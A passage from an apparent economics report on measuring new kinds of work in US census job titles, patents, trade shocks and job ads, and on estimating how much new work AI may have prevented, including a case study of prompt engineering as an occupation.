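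If imputation overstated new work since 1940 by the same proportion as new work since 1970, the 60% estimate would fall to about 33%. The error is probably smaller for the longer period, since job titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had more time to gain workers. Even so, the claim that most Americans work in jobs that did not exist in 1940 is much less certain than its popularity suggests.

How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to know. Autor and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the two methods for how all new work is distributed across occupations, but only 0.51 for the share of each occupation's workers who do new work. The higher correlation partly reflects occupation size, because larger occupations tend to contain more new work. Across the 12 broad groups in the paper, a group's share of total employment alone has a correlation of about 0.87 with its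 share of measured new work. Imputation helps identify which occupations are creating new work at a high rate, but a correlation of 0.51 means that it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that rate.

By the direct method, 7.2% of workers in 1950 were in titles added since 1930. Multiplying this two-decade share by 2.5 to match the modern window of five decades gives 18.0%, almost the same as the modern figure. Autor and colleagues caution against taking this as evidence that new work has appeared at a steady pace, because employment in new titles does not grow linearly. They also had to match the 1950 answers with different software and a stricter threshold of 0.7.

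### Who does new work and what it pays

Matching individuals can also show who would lose if new work stopped appearing. Workers with advanced degrees are the most likely to do new work. They are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in a new job title than people of the same age, sex and race, in the same occupation, industry and county, whose education ended at high school.

Age makes less difference. Autor and colleagues describe new work as done disproportionately by young people. Within the same occupation, people under 30 are more likely to do it than people aged 30 to 54, but only by about 0.4 points. Without adjusting for occupation, the older group is more likely to do it, by 1.3 points. These comparisons combine titles that entered the index at any time between 1970 and 2018, so they cannot show who takes up a title in its first few years, when youth may matter more.

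The occupations that gain new titles have changed. In 1950 more than four in ten people doing new work were in production or clerical jobs, near the middle of the pay range. In 2011–2023 a similar share were professionals or managers, the two best-paid groups. For people without a four-year degree, new work has moved towards health and personal services, which usually pay less. Health services employ 3.3% of workers but account for 9.6% of new work. A slowdown in new work would hurt graduates most, but it would also close off one of the few fields where new specialities still appear for everyone else.

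New work also pays better. To measure by how much, Autor and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

log of earnings = β × (1 if the person does new work, 0 if not) + year + personal characteristics + occupation + industry + county + error

The coefficient β is the wage premium in log points. For small values, one log point is about 1%. They also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to label each new title as linked to technology or not. They checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 95. The table shows how the premium in 2011–2023 shrinks as they compare more similar people.

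| Adjusting for | All new work | Technology-linked | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | 15.6 | 45.1 | 1.3 |
| Also occupation | 2.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Also personal characteristics | 2.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Also industry and county | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

Most of the raw gap exists because new titles cluster in occupations that already pay well. This also explains why Lin found a far larger premium, of over 30 log points in 1990 and 2000. He could only compare workers in occupations with many new titles to those in occupations with few, so his figure includes the pay difference between, for example, network analysts and shop assistants.

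The premium is higher for newer titles. With all the adjustments, it is 4.7 log points for titles added between 2000 and 2018, 1.6 for those added between 1980 and 2000, and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think that new work pays more because the necessary expertise is scarce, and that the advantage fades as more people acquire it. Alternatively, recent titles may have paid better from the start than older ones did. They consider this less likely because the same decline appears in both technology-linked and other titles, but they cannot rule it out with data from only one period.

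Suppose AI prevents a new technology-linked speciality from emerging, and a worker who would have taken it up instead earns $80,000 under an older title in the same occupation. By these estimates, she earns about $3,100 a year less as a result. For the average kind of new work, the loss is about $1,500. Both figures assume that the new work itself causes the wage premium. If people who take up new titles are more able in ways the survey does not record, they would have earned more anyway, and the loss is smaller. If the worker can't get into the occupation at all, the loss is much larger, and the premium can't be used to estimate it.

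People who miss out on one new kind of job may also be less likely to get the next. Autor and colleagues linked 1.8 million workers between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Of those who did new work in 1940, 19% were doing new work in 1950, compared with 7% of the others. Some of the first group had kept the same job, but the group was also over-represented in titles that entered the index after 1940. After adjusting for 1940 wages and other characteristics, people who had done new work in 1940 earned about 0.7 log points more in 1950, an estimate only just distinguishable from zero.

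### Faults in the index

The bureau adds titles far more consistently than it removes them. It deleted some obsolete titles from the 2000 edition, but it doesn't do this systematically because an old title may appear on a form again. Autor and colleagues therefore consider the index unsuitable for measuring work that has disappeared. If AI eliminated all the jobs under 100 titles while the economy created 10 new titles, the index would show 10 additions and no losses. Obsolete titles also distort imputation. If 40 of the 190 old titles in the earlier example had no workers left, the 10 new titles would make up 6.3% of the 160 titles still in use, but the method would still give 5%.

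The bureau has also put much more effort into some editions than others. It made few additions in 1990 and 2010, which Autor and colleagues attribute to its administrative priorities rather than a lull in new work. A researcher who compared the raw counts would see new work fall sharply in the 1980s, recover in the 1990s, and fall sharply again in the 2000s. To avoid this, the 2026 paper combines the 1990 and 2000 additions into one group and the 2010 and 2018 additions into another. Each group therefore covers about two decades, which is too long to isolate a change that might have begun with generative AI. A short list of new titles in the 2020s would be just as hard to interpret, since AI and a staff shortage at the bureau would both produce one.

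Coding software may have delayed the addition of new kinds of work to the index. Clerks see only the answers that the software could not place. If the software assigns "AI trainer" to an existing occupation because the word "trainer" matches, no clerk would see the title and report it. The bureau's analysts review the survey results each year and could catch some of these cases. In 2019 the bureau also changed the layout of the survey's occupation questions and the examples beside them, which may have affected how much detail people give. The 2026 paper pools answers from before and after the change.

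The newest edition of the index in either study by Autor and colleagues is from 2018, but the Census Bureau has updated the index since then. It made minor revisions during the 2020 data year, according to its *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations*, which put the total at over 32,000 titles. Some of the additions were for data scientists, whose answers coders had previously assigned to many different occupations. The bureau's FAQ page, revised in August 2026, describes the index as continuously updated and gives a total of over 33,000. The difference between the two totals is not a count of new work, because nobody has removed the rewordings and duplicates from it.

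Such revisions can also make jobs seem to vanish. In 2020 the bureau moved some titles from "Supervisors of personal care and service workers" to "Personal service managers, all other". The estimated number of supervisors then fell by more than the pandemic could explain, while the number of managers rose. An analyst who didn't know about the change might have blamed the fall on a technology that was spreading at the time.

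The 2026 paper stops at the 2018 list, so it counts people whose job titles emerged later as doing existing work, even if they answered the survey in 2023. Its 18.3% figure therefore leaves out the specialities that generative AI has created and gives no evidence about those it has prevented.

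## Estimating how much new work should have appeared

Between 1940 and 2018 the Census Bureau added 178 new titles for office machine operators, including "Univac operator" and "Xerox-machine operator" in 1960. It has added only a handful in recent decades, such as "Flat sorting machine clerk" in 2018. Over the same period it added 258 titles for automobile mechanics, and it was still adding them at the end, including "Hybrid car mechanic". These counts come from the appendix by Autor and colleagues. Without an estimate of how many new titles to expect, we can't tell from the counts whether something held back new specialities in office machinery or employers had no use for more of them.

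The simplest estimate is the occupation's own past rate. If an occupation gained 25 titles in one decade, a researcher could expect 25 in the next. But the bureau's effort to record new titles is uneven, so a fall from 25 to 15 may reflect its staffing more than the labour market. The count also varies by chance. If titles arrived at random at a steady average of 25 a decade, it would typically vary by about five in either direction.

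Autor and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing occupations within the same decade, when the same edition and staff effort apply to all of them. The expected number of new titles for one occupation then depends on how many titles other occupations gained in that decade, adjusted for whatever makes new titles more likely. They studied two such influences, inventions and changes in demand.

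### Linking patents to occupations

To measure inventions, they used the full text of every US utility patent (the ordinary kind, which protects how something works) issued between 1920 and 2018. They then gave each occupation two texts. Its job titles in the census index stand for what the occupation produces, and its task descriptions in the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* stand for what its workers do. A patent that resembles the job titles counts as an *augmentation innovation*, a technology that improves or extends what an occupation produces. A patent that resembles the task descriptions counts as an *automation innovation*, a technology that does tasks workers now do. The procedure is otherwise the same for both:

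1. **Clean the texts.** Software removes common words such as "is" and "above", keeps the nouns and verbs, and reduces each to its basic form.
2. **Turn words into vectors.** Each word becomes a list of numbers, called a word embedding, and words with related meanings have similar lists. "Research" and "quantify" share no letters to speak of, but each is among the other's three nearest neighbours. Software that only counted shared words would miss the connection.
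3. **Average the vectors.** The average for each document gives more weight to words that are frequent in it but rare elsewhere.
4. **Compare the documents.** A score called cosine similarity measures how closely a patent's vector points in the same direction as an occupation's.
5. **Keep the closest matches.** Only the top 15% of patent–occupation pairs in each decade count as matches.
6. **Weight by citations and add up.** A patent that later patents cite often counts for more.

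The weights in step 3 are known as TF-IDF, for term frequency and inverse document frequency:

weight of a word = (times it appears ÷ words in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ documents containing it)

Suppose a patent has 200 words after cleaning, and "fingernail" and "method" each appear 10 times. If one patent in 10,000 contains "fingernail", that word's weight is 0.05 × 9.2, or 0.46. If half of all patents contain "method", its weight is only 0.05 × 0.69, or 0.035, about one-thirteenth as much.

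For a patent vector p and an occupation vector j, the score in step 4 is

similarity = (p · j) ÷ (length of p × length of j)

With vectors of two numbers, a patent at (3, 4) and an occupation at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. The same patent would score zero with an occupation at (4, −3). Chemical patents and others full of technical terms score low with every occupation, so the researchers subtract each patent's median score before ranking the pairs.

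The 15% threshold is generous, giving the average patent about 45 matches among about 300 occupations. Autor and colleagues tried thresholds from 20% down to 1% and got similar results, though the signal weakened at the strictest thresholds. Each patent is weighted by its number of citations divided by the average for patents issued in the same year, so three matched patents with 20, 10 and no citations add up to 3 when the average is 10. Leaving the weights out gave qualitatively identical results.

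A 1999 patent for a "Method of strengthening and repairing fingernails" is an example of an augmentation match. The software linked it to the census occupation "Miscellaneous personal appearance workers" because the titles in that occupation include "Technician, fingernail". A 1976 patent for an "Automatic mail processing apparatus" counts as automation for mail and paper handlers because it resembled the descriptions of their tasks. Products other than machines can also count as automation. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matched the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, presumably because customers who can wash a coat at home need those workers less.

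The same patent can augment one occupation and automate another. Patents for storing confidential information, for example, matched the job titles of computer scientists and the tasks of billing clerks.

These labels are based on similarity between texts, and nobody checked how each invention affected workers. A new way to strengthen fingernails could give salons another service to sell, or it could let customers do without the salon. The case for the labels is that they predict opposite changes in employment. In the estimates that Autor and colleagues consider causal, 10% more augmentation exposure raises an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, and 10% more automation exposure lowers it by 0.42%.

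### How many titles the patents predict

The basic regression for new titles is

log of expected new titles = β₁ × log(augmentation patents) + β₂ × log(automation patents) + β₃ × share of employment + decade effect

The employment share accounts for large occupations tending to gain more titles. The decade effect absorbs anything that changes the number of new titles in every occupation at once, including the bureau's effort. In the stricter version, each of 12 broad occupational groups has its own decade effect, so engineers, for example, are compared with other professionals and not with cleaners. The researchers fit a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary more than chance alone would imply.

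Because the equation uses logarithms on both sides, β₁ is an elasticity. Over the whole period it is 0.21, so an occupation with 10% more augmentation patents gains about 2% more new titles in a decade. The table converts the estimates from the stricter version into the same terms. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. (The instrumented estimates use a method described below.)

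| Period and method | New titles with 10% more augmentation exposure | New titles with 10% more automation exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–2018, count model | +2.0% (1.4 to 2.7) | +0.2% (−0.5 to 1.0) |
| 1940–1980, count model | +2.5% (1.7 to 3.4) | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.8) |
| 1980–2018, count model | +1.3% (0.9 to 1.7) | −0.5% (−1.7 to 0.6) |
| 1940–2018, instrumented | +1.9% (0.6 to 3.2) | +0.4% (−1.4 to 2.2) |
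| 1940–1980, instrumented | +2.4% (0.2 to 4.7) | +1.5% (−1.8 to 4.9) |
| 1980–2018, instrumented | +1.5% (0.4 to 2.6) | −1.3% (−3.1 to 0.6) |

A 10 percent difference in patents is small, because occupations vary widely in augmentation exposure. One standard deviation of exposure corresponds to about 34 times as many patents. With an elasticity of 0.21, that predicts roughly twice as many new titles. The relationship also holds within 11 of the 12 broad occupational groups, all except transportation.

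Automation exposure has no robust effect on new titles. When the regression includes only automation exposure, occupations with 10% more automation patents gain about 1.2% more titles. But occupations with more automation patents usually have more augmentation patents too. The correlation between the two exposures was 0.63 in 1940–1980 and 0.74 in 1980–2018. Once the regression includes both, the apparent effect of automation almost disappears.

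Automation and augmentation have a correlation of 0.74, which makes them hard to tell apart, and the estimates rely on the occupations where they diverge. After 1980, radiologic technologists and machinists had a lot of automation relative to augmentation, while the reverse was true of industrial engineers. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may partly reflect errors in sorting the patents. It may also arise because growing demand for an occupation's output gives inventors a reason to work on both kinds of technology.

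The augmentation result could be circular. If the index already contains a new title such as "Technician, fingernail" when the software looks for matches, the software can match that title to patents that then appear to explain it. To address this, the researchers removed new titles before matching, and the elasticity fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. When they matched patents to the list from the start of each four-decade period, it was 0.16.

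The choice of statistical model makes a bigger difference. A Poisson model, another standard method for counts, gives 0.32, so the same 10% would predict 3% more titles instead of 2%. Any expected count calculated from these estimates would therefore have to allow for uncertainty about the size of the effect, though not about its direction.

### Inventions that did not respond to demand

The regression could mislead if something else drives both patents and titles, because patents would then predict titles without causing them. As the population ages, for instance, demand for hearing care might lead inventors to patent better hearing aids and lead clinics to hire new kinds of specialist.

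To isolate inventions with a different origin, Autor and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which shifts the supposed cause but should affect the outcome only through it. Their instrument is exposure to breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. They defined breakthroughs as the top 10% of patents in each decade on a measure developed by the economist Bryan Kelly and his co-authors. A patent ranks high on this measure if its text differs from that of patents in the previous five years but resembles that of patents in the next ten.

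Breakthroughs precede waves of other patents. Across 119 classes of technology, those with 10% more breakthroughs had about 4% more patents of all kinds 20 years later, after adjusting for how many ordinary patents they had earlier. Classes with more patents were no more likely to produce breakthroughs in the following decade.

To apply the instrument, the researchers first predict each occupation's recent patents from whether it was above the median for matched breakthroughs 20 years before, adjusting for whether it was above the median for all patents at that time. They then estimate how new titles respond to the predicted patents alone. The results, in the lower half of the table, are close to the simple estimates.

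This is good evidence that inventions create new titles, but the method could overestimate the effect of recent patents. If a breakthrough directly created a speciality that took 20 years to become common enough to list, the method would attribute the title to later patents instead of to the breakthrough.

The evidence that inventions now create less new work than they used to is weaker. In the count model, the elasticity falls from 0.26 before 1980 to 0.14 afterwards, more than sampling error would explain. In the instrumented estimates it falls from 0.25 to 0.15, but the ranges around those estimates are so wide that it may not have fallen at all. The instrument is also weak for the earlier period. Its F-statistic, which measures how well breakthroughs predict later patents, is about 8.7 for augmentation, and economists usually want at least 10.

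Changes in the bureau's effort probably don't explain the decline. If its staff captured half as many new titles in every occupation, every count would halve and the elasticity would stay the same. The elasticity would change only if the bureau became worse at noticing titles in the occupations that inventions affect most. Autor and colleagues also find that employment responds less to augmentation after 1980, and employment figures do not depend on the index.

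### New titles lost to Chinese imports

The closest precedent for measuring prevented new work is research on imports from China, which from the early 1990s cut demand for the products of many American manufacturers. Because this outside event hit some occupations harder than others, researchers could compare how many new job titles each went on to gain. Within production work, for example, the imports affected textile sewing machine operators far more than power plant operators.

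The measure of exposure uses the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries, because American imports could also rise for reasons to do with American demand:

exposure = 100 × sum over industries of (share of the occupation's workers in the industry × growth in those imports ÷ size of the US market in 1988)

One unit is therefore growth in imports equal to 1% of the 1988 US market, averaged over the industries that employ the occupation's workers. If 20% of them work in an industry where imports grew by 5% of the market, and the rest work in industries with no import growth, exposure is 1. The notes to the results of Autor and colleagues do not repeat the unit, so the conversion here assumes that the regression uses the measure exactly as their appendix defines it.

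The estimated coefficients, multiplied by 100, are between −15 and −18 when occupations are compared within broad groups. Dividing one by 100 and taking the exponential gives the factor by which new titles change when exposure is one unit higher. For −17.5, exp(−0.175) is 0.84, so an occupation that would have gained 25 new titles gains 21. The table shows the same conversion for four versions of the regression. The second pair of columns comes from a placebo test of whether exposure after 1990 predicts new titles in 1970–1990, before the imports arrived.

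| Adjustments | Titles gained in 1990–2018, if 25 expected | Approximate 95% range | Titles gained in 1970–1990 (placebo) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decade, occupation size and total share of workers in affected industries | 22.7 | 20.1 to 25.5 | 28.9 | 17.3 to 48.2 |
| Also broad occupational group | 21.4 | 19.3 to 23.7 | 26.0 | 17.4 to 38.8 |
| Also augmentation exposure | 21.0 | 19.0 to 23.2 | 24.3 | 18.7 to 31.5 |
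| Also change in employment share | 20.9 | 18.9 to 23.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 to 31.4 |

The placebo test found no effect, which suggests that the exposed occupations were not already falling behind and makes the causal reading more likely. But its ranges are wide. In the version with every adjustment, the placebo estimate is 24.6 but could be as low as 19.2, so the test cannot rule out an earlier decline as large as the later one.

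The last row matters most for prevented jobs. Imports reduced employment in exposed occupations, and these occupations also developed fewer specialities than others that changed in size by the same amount. Having fewer workers to report new titles explains little of this result, because adjusting for the change in employment hardly alters the estimate. Autor and colleagues summarise the result as "fewer jobs and less new work".

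With this design, a researcher can work back from the titles that did appear to the number that did not:

missing titles = observed titles × (exp(−coefficient × exposure) − 1)

For an occupation with 21 new titles, a coefficient of −0.175 and one unit of exposure, the estimate is four missing titles. The number of jobs this represents depends on how many workers each title would have had. Four titles would represent 2,000 people at 500 workers each, or 8,000 at 2,000 each. Some of those people may instead hold older kinds of job in the same occupation.

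Adding up the missing titles does not give a national total either. The comparison assumes that imports did not affect the less exposed occupations, but work may have moved to them. Autor and colleagues cite research in which import competition led to relatively more employment in managerial occupations, which contain a lot of new work. If the shock caused some of that new work, part of what production workers lost appeared elsewhere, and the gap between more and less exposed occupations overstates the net loss.

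### When demand grows

If lower demand prevents new job titles, higher demand should create them. Autor and colleagues tested this using changes in the age of the American population. They used surveys of household spending between 2002 and 2018 to estimate how much people of each age spend on each type of product. They combined these estimates with the number of people of each age from 1980 onwards to predict changes in spending, then assigned these to industries and finally to occupations. The large generation born after the Second World War was raising children in the 1980s and 1990s, and by 2018 much of it was over 55, so its spending shifted for reasons that had little to do with technology.

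Occupations that served the growing age groups gained more new titles. In the simplest regression, the main text gives an effect of about 1.8% more titles for 10% more exposure. But the appendix defines exposure as a scaled change in the logarithm of predicted demand. That definition doesn't obviously fit the main text's reading, so the direction of the result is more dependable than its size. The method also assumes that people of a given age spent money in much the same way in 1980 as in the 2000s.

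Population change helps explain new titles among housekeepers, waiters, food preparation workers and licensed practical nurses, where there are few augmenting inventions. Patents mainly explain new titles among electrical engineers and computer systems analysts. Exposure to population change and exposure to patents are almost uncorrelated, so an expected count based on patents alone would be too low for much of the service work done by people without degrees.

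Autor and colleagues (2026) study a much older shock, the construction of manufacturing plants during the Second World War. They use individual census answers from 1940 and 1950 to link new work to the places and broad sectors where plants were built, and conclude that particular demand shocks can explain where and when some new work emerged. Unlike the trade study, theirs can count the people who do new work in each place, so an estimate of missing new work would be in workers rather than job titles. A modern version would need to identify where AI reduced demand, which is harder than finding where factories were built.

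### Inferring new tasks from labour's share of income

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the labour share, the part of each industry's income that goes to workers, instead of job titles or patents. In their task model, that share falls when machines take over tasks and rises when new tasks for people appear. It also changes when wages rise or fall relative to the cost of capital, because firms then use a little more of whichever has become cheaper. They estimated this price effect, assuming that firms substitute between labour and capital only to a limited extent, and attributed the rest of the change to tasks.

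Suppose labour's share in an industry falls by 5% over five years, and the price effect accounts for 1%. The method counts the other 4% as displacement. If the unexplained change is positive, it counts as reinstatement, or new tasks. Adding up the industries gives a rate for the economy:

| Period | Displacement, per year | Reinstatement, per year | Net, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% | −0.01% |
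| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% | −0.35% |

The earlier rate can serve as the expected rate for the later period. New tasks fell short of it by 0.12% of labour demand a year, or about 3.6% over three decades. Faster displacement reduced labour demand by 0.22% a year, or about 6.6%. By this estimate, new work that did not appear accounts for roughly a third of the deterioration after 1987. These are percentages of labour demand, so the 3.6% does not translate directly into a number of missing jobs.

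The calculation assumes that each industry either automates or adds new tasks in each five-year window, but not both. If automation reduces an industry's labour share by 4% and new tasks raise it by 3%, the method records 1% of displacement and no new tasks. The estimated displacement and reinstatement rates are therefore probably both too low. The estimated reinstatement rate could also fall even if as many new tasks appear as before, because automation offsets more of their effect. Higher profit margins would also reduce labour's share, and the method would count this as displacement.

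Autor and colleagues consider their findings consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's, since both suggest that the forces creating work have weakened in recent decades and that automation has become more damaging. The agreement is some evidence for these conclusions because the data are so different. But the two studies measure different quantities, and neither can show that new work should have continued at its post-war pace.

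### Applying the design to AI

A study of AI modelled on the trade shock research would need the new titles that entered the index after generative AI spread, and a measure of how strongly AI affected each occupation. The researcher would estimate how the number of new titles varies with exposure to AI, adjusting for other inventions and for demand, and then apply the formula for missing titles. A placebo test on the years before 2022 would be essential, because AI mostly affects office and professional jobs, which were already gaining titles quickly.

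Suppose occupations exposed to AI used to gain 30 new job titles for every 25 in other occupations, and both groups gain 25 after AI arrives. A simple comparison would show no gap, although the exposed group gained about five fewer titles than expected from its past lead.

No such study is possible yet, for a start because the cleaned list of new titles ends with the 2018 edition. Even with a newer list, the researcher would have to decide how AI prevents new work, and the existing coefficients fit only some of the possibilities:

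- **Lower demand.** AI may act like import competition if customers buy an AI service in place of what an occupation produces. But AI can also make the occupation's own output cheaper and so increase sales, which Chinese imports did not do for American factories. The coefficient of −0.175 cannot simply be carried over.
- **Fewer augmenting inventions.** AI may draw inventors away from technologies that create specialities. With the post-1980 elasticity of 0.14, a 20% fall in augmentation patents would reduce 25 expected titles to about 24. To lose four titles this way, patents would have to fall by 72%.
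- **Automation of existing tasks.** The regressions give no robust reason to expect fewer new titles from this, though they do predict fewer jobs.
- **Automation of tasks that never became jobs.** If employers never hired anyone for a kind of work, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* has no description of it for a patent to match. The loss could appear only as a shortfall that the regression does not explain, along with every other unexplained influence.

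Patents are also a slow measure of AI. The method dates a patent by when it was issued, usually a couple of years or more after the inventor applied. The instrument is much slower, because it takes ten years of later patents to identify a breakthrough, and its effects are measured 20 years later. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so a study that treated it as a breakthrough in this way would have to wait until the late 2030s.

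Whether patents cover AI well enough is debatable. Autor and colleagues write that AI innovations are "well represented in patents", citing research by the economist Michael Webb, and think their method could help sort AI into augmentation and automation. They also note that patents miss some innovation and over-represent inventions that are hard to keep as trade secrets. An AI company can keep its training methods secret, and other developers publish theirs for anyone to use. Patent counts also don't measure how much an invention is used. One chatbot that millions of office workers use every day may affect their occupations more than thousands of unused patents.

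Exposure scores rank occupations but don't measure the size of the effect. Autor and colleagues warn that the sizes of their scores are not precise enough to settle whether automation has sped up over the decades. The threshold adds to the difficulty because it is reset every decade so that 15% of pairs count as matches. That share would stay the same even if AI patents resembled the work of nearly every occupation more closely than any earlier technology did. Scores based on which tasks AI can do have a similar weakness, since an occupation that scores 0.8 won't necessarily lose twice as much new work as one that scores 0.4.

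The decade effect is a more basic obstacle because, along with the bureau's changing effort, it removes anything that AI does to all occupations equally. If AI cut new titles by 30% in every occupation, the regression would find no effect. Estimating that loss would require a separate forecast of the total number of new titles, and that total is the figure the bureau's effort distorts most.

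## Finding new work created since the last census index

The cleaned list of new census titles stops in 2018, so researchers need other sources to find the work that generative AI has created. Job advertisements, professional profiles and résumés, official occupation lists, and worker surveys can each identify some of it. The table compares how soon each source picks up a new kind of work, whose work it covers, and what it tends to count by mistake.

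| Source | Delay | Coverage | Typical false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Days or weeks | Posts advertised online, with too many in technology and at larger employers | Old jobs with new names, one employer's in-house titles |
| Profiles and résumés | Months | People who use a site or are looking for work | Fashionable titles and words that people choose for themselves |
| O\*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations | Months for new tasks, years for new occupations | The whole economy, in about 1,000 occupations | Ordinary tasks missing from the previous edition |
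| Standard Occupational Classification | About ten years | The whole economy | Occupations that officials split or regrouped |
| Surveys of workers | Weeks | Anyone in the sample, including people whose jobs nobody advertised | Misread questions and careless answers |

### Official lists

American statistical agencies share a set of occupation codes called the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), and the current version dates from 2018. The government asked for comments on a new version in June 2024. It expects to announce the final structure in 2027, and agencies will start using it in 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*. An occupation that emerged in 2023 will therefore wait at least five years for its own code. There will be no earlier figures under that code, so it will be hard to tell how fast the occupation had grown.

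O\*NET describes what workers in each occupation do. Its staff update it several times a year, but new occupations enter slowly. According to O\*NET, its 2019 structure has 1,016 titles and added four "new and emerging" occupations in cybersecurity. In *Noise Is Signal*, Rawat (2026) searched the O\*NET website for "prompt engineer" in June 2026 and got 20 occupations, including aerospace engineers and a category for entertainers, but none described the role.

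O\*NET adds tasks more quickly. The August 2026 release has emerging tasks for 49 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?*. But an "emerging" task is often one that the previous description left out. Tasks marked as new include coaching staff on sales tactics and approving the payroll, both of which managers have done for generations.

Private lists have the same problem. Lightcast, a company that sells data on job ads, added 25 occupations to the seventh version of its list, but only seven were completely new concepts. It moved 14 up from a more detailed level and made four by splitting existing occupations. Lightcast's *List of changes in LOT v7* lists "Artificial Intelligence Engineer" alongside "Mover" and "Laborer".

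### A procedure for job advertisements

Job ads are the quickest source, but a raw count of unfamiliar titles is close to useless. A more careful count takes five steps:

1. Collect every title, with its employer, date and description, from the same job sites throughout. The search should include titles that don't mention AI, since other kinds of new work matter just as much for judging what AI has prevented.
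2. Merge variants. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, puts "Applied AI Engineer" and "AI Engineer – Urgently Needed" under the single label "AI Engineer".
3. Set a minimum number of employers and months, such as 20 employers and 12 months.
4. Apply the same rules to ads from a baseline year before generative AI, and keep only the titles that fail there.
5. Read a sample of descriptions for each remaining title and check whether the tasks are new.

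Skipping the first step can make the data show growth that didn't happen. Rawat's sample of ads rose from 10,934 to 15,368 in one quarter of 2024 because it began to cover more sites. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a sharp increase in AI terms after 2021, but it pools 13 sources, several of which contain only AI or data jobs. If those sources supply a larger share of the ads in later years, AI terms will become more common in the data even if no employer has changed its requirements.

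Most online job titles can be merged with titles already on record. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) reports that 80% of online job titles exactly matched a title in the Labor Department's database, and that labelling common unmatched titles by hand raised the share to 89.5%. Any new titles are probably in the remaining 10.5%, along with misspellings and in-house names.

Indeed's own threshold shows why the number of employers matters. Indeed Hiring Lab counts a title as "AI-touched" if at least five ads in a quarter include AI in the employer's wording, and a single large company could post all five. Rawat came across this with "AI Solutions Architect", which looked like an emerging occupation in 2023 but came almost entirely from one cloud provider. The remedy was a concentration index:

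concentration = sum over employers of (employer's share of the ads)²

If one employer posts 70% of the ads and 30 others post 1% each, the concentration index is 0.49, above the 0.40 at which Rawat's system warns the reviewer. A minimum number of months is meant to exclude short-lived titles such as "AI Content Moderator", for which ads multiplied and then collapsed within one or two quarters.

The choice of baseline also changes the result. Indeed Hiring Lab counted 264 AI-touched job titles in the United States in early 2022, 159 in early 2023 and 822 in early 2026, so the number tripled from the first baseline and quintupled from the second. Indeed's percentages also imply that about 10,000 titles had at least five ads in both 2022 and 2026. Employers therefore seem mostly to have added AI to existing titles, though Indeed keeps its labels consistent over time and may be slow to register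 new ones.

Researchers who keep the full text of old ads can correct a baseline later. If a term becomes important in 2026, they can search for it in much earlier ads. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* describes a system built on 752.6 million Chinese job ads that can rescan its entire history in hours once the vocabulary is corrected.

The last step, reading the ads to tell new work from familiar jobs, takes the most effort. Indeed Hiring Lab treats American ads such as "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included" as familiar jobs described in new language. Software can help with the reading. *Beyond Job Titles* (2026) used one language model to propose differences between occupations or months, and a second to check them against ads from companies the first model had not seen. But its ads start in December 2025, so it has no baseline from before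 generative AI.

Rawat provides a rare estimate of how often such a search goes wrong. Rawat's software groups ads by the meaning of their descriptions, then looks for small clusters among the 13% to 16% of ads that fit no large group. It scores each cluster on, among other things, how alike its ads are, how unusual their skills are and how steadily it grows. Human reviewers judged 120 clusters, and the published rates imply that about 25 were real emerging occupations. With the usual cut-off, the software found 17 of these, missed eight and wrongly flagged about five other clusters. With a stricter cut-off, it wrongly flagged about three but found only 13 of the 25.

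A high score doesn't prove that an occupation is new. Rawat counts data engineers and DevOps engineers (who automate the release and running of software) as successes because the software flagged them two or three quarters before they formed large groups in 2023, but employers had already been hiring both for years. An established job can look new if a sample of about 8,000 to 15,000 ads a quarter contains too few examples of it.

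### The case of the prompt engineer

Prompt engineers write and refine the instructions that people give to AI models. In 2023 this looked like a new profession, with salaries above $300,000. Searches for the role on Indeed rose from two per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then fell to between 20 and 30, according to People Matters. Many people called themselves prompt engineers on LinkedIn. But Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed, said employers rarely used the title and usually folded the work into roles such as machine learning engineer, according to TechSpot. By May 2025, Fortune was describing prompt engineering as a skill that all workers need to master.

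Someone who counted new occupations from searches or profiles in the spring of 2023 would have found that prompt engineer was a large one. In the third quarter of 2024, Rawat's software still ranked it first among emerging occupations, based on 118 ads. Those ads made up less than 1% of the quarter's sample, which includes two specialist technology job boards. Both findings can be right, because a few employers may hire prompt engineers while most give the task to existing staff.

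Fashions in job titles can distort the count in both directions. If a company refills a machine learning engineer's post under the title "prompt engineer", the number of people counted in new work rises by one although the number of jobs hasn't changed. If the company returns to the old title two years later, a job seems to disappear, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that AI had prevented it.

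### Résumés and profiles

Résumés can show whether a new title has a distinct group of workers behind it. Nordfors (2026), in *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, examined 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026. The test of an occupation has two parts: its specialised words must appear together more often than chance would predict, and the people who use them must resemble each other in other ways as well. Both parts use a ratio of this kind:

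cohesion = share of pairs in the group with a stronger link than chance predicts ÷ the same share in the comparison set

AI terms passed the test easily. In the second half of 2025, 86% of pairs of AI terms had such a link, compared with 41% for technical terms in general, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio rose from 1.0 in December 2023 to 1.7 a month later.

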